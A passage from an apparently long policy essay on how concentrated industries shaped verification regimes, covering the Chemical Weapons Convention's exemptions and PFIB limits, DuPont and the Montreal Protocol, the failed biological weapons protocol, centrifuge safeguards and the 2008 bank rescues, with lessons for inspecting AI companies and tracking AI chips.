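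Some sites avoided inspection by accident, because their declarations were unclear. The OPCW's staff asked the government to explain the declaration and did not inspect the site until they had an answer. The U.S. Embassy in The Hague (2004) calculated that at least 37 declared sites avoided inspection in 2003 for this reason. Member states had already noticed that a government could shield a plant by not replying, and they were drafting a 90-day deadline for answers.

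### Exemptions for whole categories

The residual class exempts sites that make only hydrocarbons, such as oil refineries, and sites that make only explosives. A refinery that also makes more than 200 tonnes a year of some other organic chemical has to declare like any other plant. The explosives exemption suits governments as much as companies, since many explosives plants work for the armed forces.

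Member states also exempted polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics. The wording gives this some basis, because the residual class covers "discrete" organic chemicals and a polymer is usually a blend of chains of different lengths. The exemption mostly benefits companies that buy the ingredients, called monomers, and turn them into plastic. Companies that make their own monomers still have to declare them.

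Fermentation has caused a longer argument. The treaty counts discrete organic chemicals "produced by synthesis" but doesn't define the phrase. Ethanol made by yeast is a discrete organic chemical, and a fuel distillery makes far more than 200 tonnes of it a year. If synthesis means only conventional chemical reactions, distilleries stay outside the regime, along with plants that grow antibiotics or amino acids in tanks. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has favoured counting biological processes, because companies can now make the same product by either route. Member states did not turn that advice into a rule in the treaty's first two decades. Counting fermentation would add many plants of little interest to weapons inspectors, but leaving it out would let a company remove a product from the regime by changing how it makes it.

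A separate exemption lets companies keep plants that produce small amounts of a chemical weapons agent as a by-product. A state must otherwise destroy or convert any chemical weapons production facility, which could alarm a company whose ordinary process creates traces of an agent. Under the treaty's definitions, which India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention publishes, a plant does not count as such a facility if the agent is an unavoidable by-product making up no more than 3 per cent of total output and the plant is open to declaration and inspection.

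In 2004 Germany wanted governments to confirm that a company must declare a Schedule 1 chemical that it makes and uses up within the same process, a practice diplomats called "captive use". Its main example was the painkiller pethidine, which chemists can make by a published route that passes through a Schedule 1 chemical. Canada, India, Denmark and Italy objected to making "rules for the sake of rules", since nobody had shown that any company worked this way. Germany and the United States thought the published route was reason enough for the rule. Drug companies did not need to lobby for the looser reading, because several governments disliked the extra rule anyway.

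### Terms fitted to one site

A facility agreement comes closer to a firm-specific term, because it applies to one named site. It can settle, for example, which areas inspectors will see and how they will take samples. The uniform rules determine whether inspectors come and how long they may stay, so the agreement affects only how they work on site.

William Reinsch of the Commerce Department promised Dixie Chemical help with such an agreement in 1997, but the U.S. Embassy in The Hague's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC): Wrap-Up of February 3-6 Industry Intersessionals* (2004) reports that two inspection team leaders told member states that the agreements did not help them plan or carry out later visits. The team leaders thought an agreement might be somewhat useful to the host country, for example if a plant had unusual safety rules.

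By March 2004, a dozen governments had supported letting the OPCW's staff skip agreements for more Schedule 2 plants. The staff would consider how complicated the plant was, how much it produced, how often inspectors would return and whether it was likely to be altered. Only Iran withheld support, arguing that the treaty made agreements the norm for Schedule 2. The American delegation understood that Iran had no Schedule 2 plants. Germany, Japan, Switzerland and the United States all favored writing fewer agreements, though we might expect their governments to have defended the agreements if the big chemical producers had valued them highly.

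The likely reason is that a company can get most of what it wants through managed access during an inspection, without revealing in advance which parts of the plant it considers sensitive. Companies of any size can do this, although those with practised staff and a lawyer on site will do it better.

### Three chemicals and ten years of argument

Part A of Schedule 2 contains three chemicals. Amiton is an old pesticide related to the nerve agents. BZ is an incapacitating drug that companies can produce while making clidinium bromide, a stomach medicine. PFIB (perfluoroisobutylene) is a toxic gas that damages the lungs. It is a waste product of making fluoromonomers, the ingredients of non-stick plastics.

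One of the criteria for listing a chemical in Schedule 2A is that nobody produces it in large commercial quantities, so a small number of producers is almost built into the class. PFIB fits well. PlasticsEurope's *Minutes Inaugural Meeting* (2009), from a working group of the European plastics association's fluoropolymers committee, list people from or acting for DuPont, Arkema, Daikin, Asahi Glass, Dyneon, W. L. Gore, Solvay and 3M. These companies could have met around one table, and did. (The minutes are evidence of how few firms there were, not of any lobbying over PFIB.)

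The treaty did not specify the concentration below which companies can ignore a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical. The OPCW's *Guidelines for Provisions Regarding Scheduled Chemicals in Low Concentrations* (1999) records that countries were applying different limits and that the question had economic consequences for the affected industries. Member states agreed on limits for Schedule 2B and Schedule 3, which contain the chemicals with large markets, in May 2000, but did not agree on limits for the three chemicals in Schedule 2A until December 2009.

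In early 2004 a British official circulated a draft that would have required companies to declare any mixture containing more than 0.1 per cent amiton or PFIB, or any amount of BZ. British experts argued that fluoromonomer plants could change their chemistry and equipment to make concentrated PFIB in large amounts. They also thought that treating Schedule 2A as leniently as Schedule 3 would defeat the purpose of ranking chemicals by risk.

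Japan, whose law set the limit at 30 per cent, led the opposition in March. Its delegation said that PFIB is a gas, so a thief would need gas cylinders and access to the production line. It said a thief would do better to steal phosgene, another choking agent that is easier to find in industry. Germany, France and India also thought the British evidence too weak to justify such a low limit, and India doubted that plants could measure one. Italy already used a limit of 0.5 per cent and Switzerland a limit of 1 per cent. Other delegations could not say what limit their own countries applied.

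One of Japan's objections was that any plant that breaks down fluoropolymers with heat also produces PFIB, and that governments would struggle to find all these plants. At a limit of 30 per cent, the rule would cover at most a few makers of fluoromonomers. At 0.1 per cent, it might cover many more businesses, most of them unaware that they had anything to do with chemical weapons. The limit would therefore determine whether the regulated industry was concentrated or dispersed.

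A similar question about a production process arose over BZ. An American paper had assumed that clidinium bromide producers could react all the ingredients at once. Italy replied that this was technically impossible, and its case for a 0.5 per cent limit depended on that claim. The United States, supported by Germany, asked for data. A handful of drug makers could have supplied the data, but the cable does not name any.

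National rules can settle an exemption before diplomats do, as they did in the United States. The 30 per cent limit was in the Commerce Department's regulations, though the US delegation told the March meeting that the statute set it and that legislators would need persuading to lower it. The 1998 statute only prevents the government from requiring reports or routine inspections for mixtures with less than 10 per cent, so the government could have lowered the limit to 10 per cent without asking Congress, and it eventually did.

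By March 2009 one group of governments wanted a limit of 1 per cent or less and another wanted around 30 per cent. The State Department told its negotiators that more technical discussion would not help and that they should press both groups to accept 10 per cent. It also wanted a deal because developing countries in the Non-Aligned Movement might use the dispute among Western governments, which concerned three rare chemicals, as a reason to delay wider inspections of ordinary organic chemical plants that had never made any of them.

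The OPCW's Executive Council agreed on a low-concentration limit in October, in the last hours of its session. The American embassy called the result "a compromise that satisfied no one". China, Germany, Japan and the United States voiced difficulties with it but did not block it. The OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits* (2009) exempt companies from declaring mixtures with 1 per cent or less of a Schedule 2A chemical. They also exempt mixtures with between 1 and 10 per cent if the company's yearly quantity is below the inspection threshold, which is 1 tonne for PFIB.

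The table applies these rules to some invented waste streams. The declaration threshold for PFIB is 100 kilograms, so all five pass it.

| PFIB in the mixture | PFIB per year | 2009 guidelines | US rules before July 2023 | US rules since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 tonnes | exempt | exempt | exempt |
| 5% | 0.5 tonnes | exempt | exempt | exempt |
| 5% | 2 tonnes | declare | exempt | exempt |
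| 20% | 0.5 tonnes | declare | exempt | declare |
| 40% | 0.5 tonnes | declare | declare | declare |

The gap in the third row remains. An American plant whose waste contains 5 per cent PFIB can produce tonnes of PFIB without a Schedule 2 declaration, because the statute forbids the government to ask for one. Other countries have been slow too. In July 2025 the OPCW was still asking governments, in its *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4*, whether they had put the decision into national law.

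### Did the few producers get a better deal?

None of these cables and decisions names a company that pressed for a particular limit. They record what governments said, and a government that quotes its existing legislation may be speaking for an industry or may want to avoid amending a law. The Commerce Department also issued its 2023 rule without inviting public comments, so companies had no formal opportunity to put their views on record.

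The countries' positions do not match where the producers were very well either. Japan, home of Daikin and Asahi Glass, opposed a low limit, as we would expect if governments were protecting their fluoropolymer makers. But Italy, where Solvay had a fluoropolymer subsidiary, already applied a limit of 0.5 per cent and argued for keeping it low.

Producers also had less at stake than the length of the dispute suggests. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its 2023 change to create few, if any, new reporting obligations for American companies. Amiton and BZ already fell under arms-export rules that require companies to keep records, and fluoromonomer producers already declared their plants and accepted inspections as part of the residual class. A Schedule 2 declaration would have given the OPCW more information about the PFIB, but it would not have given inspectors access to any new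 sites.

The final rule was less tailored than the British draft, which had separate limits for different chemicals and so could have met the different needs of makers of fluoromonomers and makers of stomach medicine. Britain itself, Italy, India and France said they would prefer one limit for all three chemicals. If a small group of companies had been winning special terms, we would expect the rule to have become more specific during the talks.

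The delay benefited any company with a mixture between the old limits and the new ones, because it did not have to declare the mixture in the meantime. But OPCW decisions normally need consensus, so one reluctant government can delay them, and a country with a thousand affected plants could have caused the same delay. The Schedule 2A limit took nine years longer to agree than the limits for Schedule 2B and Schedule 3. This could be due to the small number of producers, but Schedule 2A chemicals are also more dangerous, so governments that wanted a strict limit had more reason to refuse a compromise.

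### Five milligrams of saxitoxin

Saxitoxin is a poison that some algae produce and that accumulates in shellfish. Laboratories need tiny amounts of it as a reference when they test seafood. It is a Schedule 1 chemical because it is also a potential weapon. Until 1999, the sending and receiving countries both had to notify the OPCW at least 30 days before any transfer, so laboratories could not quickly get a fresh sample from abroad.

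Member states changed the treaty's annex to fix this. A new paragraph, 5bis, covers transfers of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes, according to the copy of the text kept by the Federation of American Scientists. Governments must still notify the OPCW, but they can do so as late as the moment of transfer. The change took effect on 31 October 1999, and Finland was the first country to report amending its law to match (OPCW 2000). An OPCW checklist of national duties (2001) lists saxitoxin as the only exception to the 30-day rule.

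The saxitoxin exemption is much narrower than anything the PFIB producers got. It applies to one substance, one use and one maximum quantity, so it can only help the few suppliers of saxitoxin and the laboratories that buy from them. But its wording describes a category, so a new supplier would qualify immediately, without having to ask anyone.

The change also posed little risk to everybody else. Five milligrams is far too little for a military stockpile, and the OPCW still learns of every transfer. The suppliers did not get everything that might have been useful to them. Paragraph 5bis changes only the notice period, so the treaty still bans a country that receives a Schedule 1 chemical from passing it on to a third country. A company that imports saxitoxin to make test kits cannot export the kits to a third country, however little of the toxin each one contains.

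Small numbers may have helped in this case because the problem was easy to describe and the solution affected nobody else. Shellfish laboratories did not have the leverage of a firm that can block a regime, since they could not have kept a single country out of the treaty.

### When a threshold has few members

The treaty's tonnage thresholds and the saxitoxin rule are both written in general terms, but changing their numbers has very different effects. Suppose 1,000 plants have yearly outputs spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 tonnes, and negotiators raise the declaration threshold from 200 to 220 tonnes. About 20 plants, with less than 1 per cent of total output, leave the regime. Their owners may be pleased, but none had much reason to campaign for the change, and few would have known it was under discussion.

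Now suppose five plants make 900, 700, 400, 210 and 100 tonnes. The same change exempts one plant with 9 per cent of the industry's output, and everyone in the negotiations knows who owns it. The owner can pay for an expert study showing that 220 tonnes is the scientifically sensible threshold, and the other four companies can pay for their own studies. Officials will find it hard to judge the argument on its merits when they know who benefits from each answer. AI negotiators would face the same problem with a threshold of a million H100-equivalents, which is just above the central estimate for Meta.

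A company can also keep its output just below the threshold. If an owner cuts production from 210 tonnes to 199, the loss of that plant matters little to an inspectorate covering 1,000 plants but a great deal to one covering five. Secrecy is also harder to keep when there are few producers. A national total for a chemical made at 50 plants reveals little about any of them, but if a country has only one producer of PFIB, the national total is that producer's own figure.

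An exemption for a category differs from one that names a company, even if only one company falls in the category. If a rival builds a second qualifying plant, the category exemption covers it automatically, and the original company can lose the exemption by changing its process. A company that wants a lasting advantage over its competitors therefore has a reason to ask for an exemption that names it.

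## Concentrated industries in other agreements: ozone, biological weapons, uranium enrichment and bank rescues

The records of the CWC rarely name a company, even where a chemical had only a handful of producers. Researchers have followed individual firms more closely in other negotiations. In the ozone negotiations, the largest producer changed sides and its industry's united opposition broke down. In a bank rescue, one bank refused to take part, although the government wanted every large bank to join.

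### DuPont and the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Its main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and non-toxic gases that companies used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam insulation, and to clean circuit boards.

The CFC industry had fewer than half a dozen major producers, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of world capacity, which is about the same as Google's recent share of AI compute.

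DuPont at first fought regulation. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. DuPont and other companies paid for research through the CMA, and DuPont asked politicians to wait two or three years for the results. It warned that industries relying on CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. DuPont later said in a position statement that it had thought there was time to do the research first because the theory predicted only gradual damage.

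The delay did not protect its American sales. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in aerosols, and other companies followed. The US government then banned most aerosol uses, while European governments refused to do the same. Because of the ban, American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market and had more factories than they needed. After allowing for inflation, CFC prices did not rise for more than a decade.

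In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A year later, two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would destroy a significant amount of ozone under almost any assumptions. One of the scientists and the director of the industry's lobbying group thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless companies acted. Without a treaty, DuPont might therefore have faced rules that its European competitors escaped, as it had in the 1970s. In September 1986 the company publicly supported an international limit on CFCs.

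A treaty also offered DuPont a way to make more money, because only governments could create a market for CFC substitutes by removing CFCs from sale. DuPont's scientists had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s, but the company had stopped funding the research because customers would not pay for substitutes while CFCs were available. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs. If they replaced only 40 per cent of the old volume at five times the old price, revenue would double (0.4 × 5 = 2), though production costs would also be higher.

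Maxwell and Briscoe think these commercial prospects explain DuPont's decision, while DuPont's managers said that they had followed the science. The events of March 1988 partly support the managers. DuPont's chairman had said that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. An international scientific panel then found that ozone was already declining over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and three weeks after the chairman's statement DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that DuPont had been moving towards substitutes since 1986 and that the panel's findings only sped this up. Either explanation fits the dates, because the bad news about ozone also made regulation more likely and substitutes more valuable.

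### What DuPont's market share was worth

In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner (2005) writes that DuPont's 1986 announcement "single-handedly destroyed" the industry's united front against CFC restrictions. A defection by one of the CMA's 180 members would have damaged a campaign much less. But DuPont could not have secured the treaty by itself. The French producer Atochem opposed it until the end of the negotiations, and the British and French governments were the most reluctant in Europe.

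DuPont could not have blocked the treaty on its own either. The protocol would take effect only after at least 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated CFC consumption in 1986. By the pivotal-firm calculation, blocking it required more than a third, so DuPont's quarter would have been too little. The rule also counted consumption by countries, not production by companies. DuPont's best chance of stopping the treaty would have been to persuade the US government to stay out, and by 1986 the company no longer wanted to.

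Developing countries had less than 20 per cent of consumption, so they couldn't stop the protocol from taking effect. They could still undermine it later, because their consumption was growing fast. Suppose industrialised countries use 80 units of CFCs and developing countries use 20. If industrialised countries halve their use, they save 40 units, but if developing countries stay out and double theirs, they cancel half of that saving. When governments agreed in London in 1990 on a complete phase-out, the industrialised countries promised developing countries a fund and easier access to substitute technology. A country's share of the industry at the time of signing can therefore understate its bargaining power.

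The protocol's terms suited DuPont fairly well. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to phase out CFCs within ten years, while DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years. The protocol required a 50 per cent cut by the end of the century. It also left out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), chemical relatives of CFCs that DuPont and others planned to sell as substitutes. HCFCs do much less damage to ozone, so leaving them out did not require a special favour to DuPont. DuPont's support also depended on US officials ensuring that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage. In London, governments protected the companies that owned the new technology by rejecting compulsory licensing.

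These terms were general, but they helped a small group of companies because the substitutes were difficult to make and each needed hundreds of millions of dollars in investment. Maxwell and Briscoe therefore count the large producers as joint winners and the small ones, especially in developing countries, as the main losers. The large producers also cooperated where they had a common interest. Soon after the treaty, 13 companies set up joint programmes to test whether the substitutes were toxic or harmed the environment. This is the kind of shared project that Olson expected small groups to manage.

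Researchers disagree about how much DuPont wanted the treaty to do. Smith (1998) says the company lobbied between 1986 and 1988 for a quick, binding agreement and then for deeper cuts. Maxwell and Briscoe report that in 1987 DuPont was still saying the science justified a limit but not an immediate reduction. Both accounts can be accurate if DuPont began supporting deeper cuts in 1988. By 1991 it was urging the EPA to move faster.

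DuPont lost power in markets where customers could do without its products. Electronics companies used a CFC to clean circuit boards, and they and the chemical companies thought it would be very hard to replace. Some electronics companies then developed other cleaning methods or changed their production so that the boards needed no cleaning. Falkner reports that world consumption of this CFC fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. In Germany, Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German company to build refrigerators that used hydrocarbons, and by 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90 per cent of the household refrigerator market. The US Congress also taxed the extra profits on CFCs and limited HCFCs, against DuPont's wishes.

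Under the ozone treaty, countries report their production, imports and exports of controlled chemicals every year, without inspectors. The CMA had already built a reliable system for counting CFC production, with DuPont's help, and the figures were easy to collect because there were so few producers. Without inspections, DuPont gave up much less confidentiality than a company does under the CWC. Its support for the treaty is therefore weak evidence that it would have let foreign inspectors into a plant where it was developing a CFC substitute.

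### The drug industry and the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, counted 140 member countries, including several that worried other governments, such as Iraq and North Korea. In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol to add a verification regime. The main proposals were declarations by sites that could make both civilian products and weapons, investigations after an accusation, and visits to declared sites without an accusation, much like the CWC's routine inspections.

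The American drug industry accepted declarations and investigations but objected to the visits. The heads of its two main associations, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) and the Biotechnology Industry Organization, called them "low-threshold challenge inspections" and said they would put companies' research at risk (quoted in Brown 2021, a presentation on the talks by a Commerce Department official responsible for treaty compliance). The industry also thought the visits were unlikely to catch anyone breaking the treaty, according to Seachrist, a reporter for the news service BioWorld. Supporters of the protocol considered the visits essential, because otherwise nobody would check a false declaration unless another country made an accusation.

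The chemical industry had taken nearly the opposite position a few years earlier, when it asked governments to extend routine inspections to many more plants. The chemical and drug industries both worked through trade associations, and no drug company had a market share like DuPont's in CFCs. Something other than a difference in concentration must therefore explain their opposite positions.

One likely cause is that the largest chemical companies had little to lose from what an inspector could learn, while drug companies depended on discoveries they had not yet sold. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on lessons from arms control for AI, adds that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons. The drug companies were in much the same position as Dixie Chemical, the small specialty producer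 that worried about inspectors in 1997, but had far more money for lobbying. They had also had a bad experience in 1994, when the State Department coordinated a visit to a Pfizer site and handled it poorly.

In March 2001 the chairman of the negotiations, Tibor Tóth, issued a compromise text that he hoped members could approve by November. On 25 July the head of the US delegation, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support it, and the talks collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). According to the Acronym Institute (2001), a disarmament research group, the delegates could not agree on a final report before the session ended in August. More than 50 states had regularly attended, but the group worked by consensus, so the United States could block an agreement alone.

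### How much the industry's objections mattered

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of what AI governance can learn from security agreements, attributes the US rejection of the protocol to concerns about proprietary information. Mahley gave this reason, but he also said that the protocol would endanger national security and would not improve countries' ability to verify compliance. He denied that lobbying by drug companies had caused the decision, but we would expect a diplomat to deny this whether or not it was true, so his denial is not much evidence either way.

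Biodefence is a good rival explanation for US opposition to the protocol. The US government researches vaccines and ways to detect biological agents, and a foreign inspector at one of its laboratories might learn which attacks the country could not defend against. BioCentury's *Biowarfare protocol threatens U.S. industry* (2001) reported that the United States opposed the protocol because it could weaken biological defences and would expose drug companies. The risk to biological defences would have been a reason to reject the protocol even if no company had objected. During the CWC talks, American negotiators had similarly narrowed the definition of a covered plant to protect their own military sites.

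Governments also disagreed about export controls. Some developing countries wanted the protocol to restrain the Australia Group, a set of governments that coordinate their restrictions on exports useful for chemical and biological weapons. The United States relied on the group and didn't want a treaty to weaken it. Daley lists commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls as reasons for the protocol's failure, without ranking them.

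The timing also counts against explaining the rejection by industry opposition alone. Drug companies had objected to visits since the 1990s, but the Clinton administration kept negotiating. The Bush administration rejected the protocol after taking office and reviewing the policy. An article published by the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such treaties, blamed the new administration's general dislike of arms-control agreements. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". If the official reasons were poor, there may have been unstated ones, but commercial lobbying is only one possibility.

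The industry could still have contributed indirectly to the protocol's defeat. It asked for strong managed access, and every such protection for companies' privacy also made cheating easier to hide. American officials could then say, with some justification, that the protocol would not catch violators. Companies can therefore help to defeat a treaty by winning concessions, even if they don't intend to.

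Daley expects a similar problem with AI. A country that fears spying will limit what it reveals, so other countries will be less sure that it is complying. Opponents of an agreement in those countries can then cite these doubts to demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the first country's fear of spying. This can happen even if no company is pivotal.

Some people in the industry were willing to work on inspections after the talks failed. In 2004 CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported that it had invited more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections of the kind of plant they worked in. CSIS hoped they would help as much as the chemical companies had in designing the CWC's procedures. But the chemical companies had run their trials before the Senate voted, when the results could still affect the outcome.

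### Six governments and the centrifuge halls

Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with a few per cent uranium-235, and weapons need much more. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas very fast, and operators connect many centrifuges into cascades to increase the effect. The same kind of plant could supply a power station or a bomb programme, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, wanted to look inside these plants.

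The owners did not want inspectors in the cascade halls, where they might learn how the centrifuges worked. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, a former IAEA inspector recalls asking to enter the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands and being refused. He says inspectors who stayed outside the halls could not give any assurance that nobody was diverting uranium or enriching it further. This is one man's memory many years later, and he dates his part in the negotiations to 1985, after the main agreement. But Walker (2017), who used government documents for *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, also found that disputes over access to sensitive areas had helped delay a standard approach for more than a decade.

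The United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia, which held the technology, set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project in November 1980. Two inspectorates, the IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom, also took part. Everyone who could refuse access to an important centrifuge plant of this kind could therefore negotiate together without a trade association. Countries that had no centrifuges were not included.

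Agreement was difficult even among a small number of parties. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands developed centrifuges together under a treaty signed at Almelo. Walker found that they had great difficulty forming a common position and sometimes failed. By late 1981 the British and West German governments feared that the Dutch would make their own agreement with the inspectors for the Almelo plant, which would have given the IAEA a precedent to cite when it asked for access elsewhere. In the example of five firms that refuse inspections together, each firm had a similar reason to make a separate deal.

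The project concluded on 4 February 1983. Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* summarises the main term as "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascade halls. The inspectorates could enter the halls without warning, which they had been unable to do at Almelo, and the owners got a limit on how often this would happen. Inspectors would do the rest of their work outside the halls.

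The owners also limited what inspectors could measure inside. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, a conference paper, describes a "go/no-go" test that inspectors would use to learn only whether the uranium is below 20 per cent enrichment, the upper limit for low-enriched uranium. They do not need the plant's exact settings for this. Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same property, which he calls "filterability", so that an inspector learns whether a company is complying and as little else as possible. He does not think anyone has yet shown that this can work for AI against a determined state.

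The approach was a category rule that was to apply equally to all six technology holders, with no separate arrangement for the Dutch. The others would probably have accepted only a common rule, because all the holders were competitors or potential competitors, and a plant with easier terms would have had an advantage. Britain and the United States also promised to follow the approach, although the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons did not oblige them, as nuclear-weapon states, to accept inspections.

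Walker's research suggests that politics contributed at least as much to this outcome as the technical experts, who found a measurement that gave each side most of what it wanted. A summary of one of his talks, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, says that the project settled cascade access and some other disputes largely by political compromise. The governments agreed on what inspectors would do in cascade halls even though they had not agreed on whether inspectors should look for undeclared activities in general.

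The negotiators were governments, several of which owned their countries' enrichment companies wholly or in part. A government that owns a plant can weigh the burden of inspections against its interest in stopping other countries from building bombs. A private company would bear the burden but gain only a little of the security. The existing treaty also required countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, so the Netherlands, West Germany, Japan and Australia could argue about how inspectors would work but could not refuse inspection altogether without breaking the treaty. AI companies are private, and no treaty yet obliges their governments to accept inspections.

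### A bank that could refuse

The 2008 bank rescues are a clear test of when a large company can refuse its government, though they did not involve inspections. The American and British governments both wanted to use public money to buy shares in their large banks, including those healthy enough to do without it. If only the weakest banks accept, the public buys only the worst investments, and the markets learn which banks are in trouble.

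In *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, Culpepper and Reinke ask why the American government succeeded and the British government failed. They argue that the American banks could not defy their regulators because their future income depended on the US market. In Britain, one large bank, HSBC, defeated the government's preferred plan for the whole industry. Culpepper (2014) reports that HSBC did only 20 per cent of its business in Britain, while even the healthy American banks earned most of their revenue at home.

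The share of a bank's business at home affects how much it can be made to accept. In the Nash bargaining example, a firm's burden was half the difference between what it would lose by refusing and what the state would lose by punishing it. Suppose that a bank's worldwide business is worth 10 and that its regulators can threaten only the part in their own country. An American bank with 70 per cent of its business at home can lose 7, and HSBC, with 20 per cent, can lose 2. If the government loses 2 by punishing either bank, the American bank accepts a burden of (7 − 2)/2 = 2.5 and HSBC accepts (2 − 2)/2 = 0. The numbers are invented apart from HSBC's 20 per cent, but in this example HSBC can refuse without being any larger than the American bank or any harder to replace.

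This result goes against the idea that a firm's share of its home market gives it power over its government. A bank that earns nearly all its income in one country may be important to that country, but it has no other major market to turn to. In a London School of Economics blog article, *The economic footprint of its banks helped the US*, Culpepper describes power between firms and governments as mutual dependence.

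By 2014 American taxpayers had made nearly $10 billion on their bank rescue, while British taxpayers had lost around $14 billion on theirs. Culpepper attributes the gap to regulatory power and the design of the schemes. HSBC's refusal can't explain all of it, because the British government also had to rescue some banks in very bad condition, and its losses depended on how those banks performed afterwards.

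Woll (2016) argues that differences in lobbying can't explain why bank rescues varied between countries. In this account, the financial industry was most powerful when it did nothing as a group. If the banks had organised a joint rescue, they would have paid for part of it. Since they did not, governments had to bear the cost. A concentrated industry could therefore lose some of its power by organising, because its members would then be able to share the cost.

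Both explanations can apply to Britain, where one bank's ability to stay out helped to prevent a scheme for the whole industry. Collective inaction helps banks because a government can't let the payment system collapse while it waits for them to act, but a government that wants to inspect factories or data centres can usually wait, pass a law and come back. Culpepper and Reinke's explanation applies more easily to inspections, because a company that does most of its business abroad has less to fear from any one government's inspectors or fines. It may also apply to companies that could move their work to another country, although moving a data centre takes much longer than declining a share purchase.

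### What the cases can and cannot prove

The table puts the same questions to the four cases and to the CWC.

| Case | Who counted | What they could refuse | What resulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWC, 1993 | Trade associations; CMA members held over 90 per cent of US capacity | Support for ratification; any single company could also go to court | Routine inspections, general thresholds and managed access |
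| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Fewer than half a dozen major CFC producers | Support for limits, and investment in substitutes | A 50 per cent cut, no limits on HCFCs at first, national reports only |
| BWC protocol, 1995–2001 | Two drug-industry associations and the US government | The associations: their support. The government: the whole protocol | No protocol |
| Hexapartite project, 1980–1983 | Six governments and two inspectorates | Entry to the cascade halls | Limited unannounced visits, with the same rules for every holder |
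| Bank rescues, 2008 | HSBC in Britain; the large banks in the United States | Public money in exchange for shares | HSBC stayed out; the American banks took part |

A single case can disprove a rule that is supposed to have no exceptions. DuPont's case shows that a dominant company won't always fight a treaty that restricts its main product. Governments can sometimes force terms on companies their economies depend on, as the American banks' case shows, but HSBC's case shows that they can't always do so. The chemical industry is evidence that an industry with many scattered plants can still have well-organised representation.

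We can't tell from these cases how often any of these things happens. Scholars studied them because something interesting occurred, so they may not be typical. If a powerful industry persuades its government not to propose an inspection regime, there are no negotiations and few documents to study. A collection of famous negotiations will therefore probably leave out some of the most successful resistance and make concentrated industries look more cooperative than they are.

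The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of concentration. For each case, one could ask whether only a few companies or technology holders mattered, whether they expected to gain from the agreement, and whether outsiders would enter their sites. These three yes-or-no questions alone have eight possible combinations of answers, and five cases can cover at most five.

| Few that mattered? | Outsiders on site? | Expected to gain? | Case |
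|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | CWC |
| Yes | No | Yes | Montreal Protocol |
| No | Yes | No | BWC protocol |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Hexapartite project |
| Yes | No | No | Bank rescues, for HSBC |

Some of these answers are debatable. The chemical companies mostly expected to avoid trade losses, and the holders of centrifuge technology gained mainly by being able to show other countries that their plants were peaceful. But in these five cases, whether the industry expected to gain matches the outcome better than the number of companies does. The three agreements that went through had industries or technology holders that expected to benefit, while the drug industry and HSBC did not. This may be a coincidence, and even if it isn't, the BWC protocol had other opponents besides the drug industry.

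None of the five cases involves a few private companies that would have to let inspectors in and would gain nothing from it. AI companies would be in that position if governments asked them to accept inspections and offered nothing in return.

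## Chip makers: Nvidia and the dispute over tracking AI chips

Nvidia designs the chips that provide most of the world's AI compute. Since May 2025, members of the US Congress have been trying to make the company and its competitors show where their exported chips end up. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers mostly evade the restrictions through shell companies that legally import chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and ship them on. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's case for the proposed law, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024.

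The proposed remedy, location verification, would be an American export rule with no foreign inspectors. Like four of the eight AI treaty proposals, though, it would need a chip designer's help in making its products checkable.

### How a chip can show where it is

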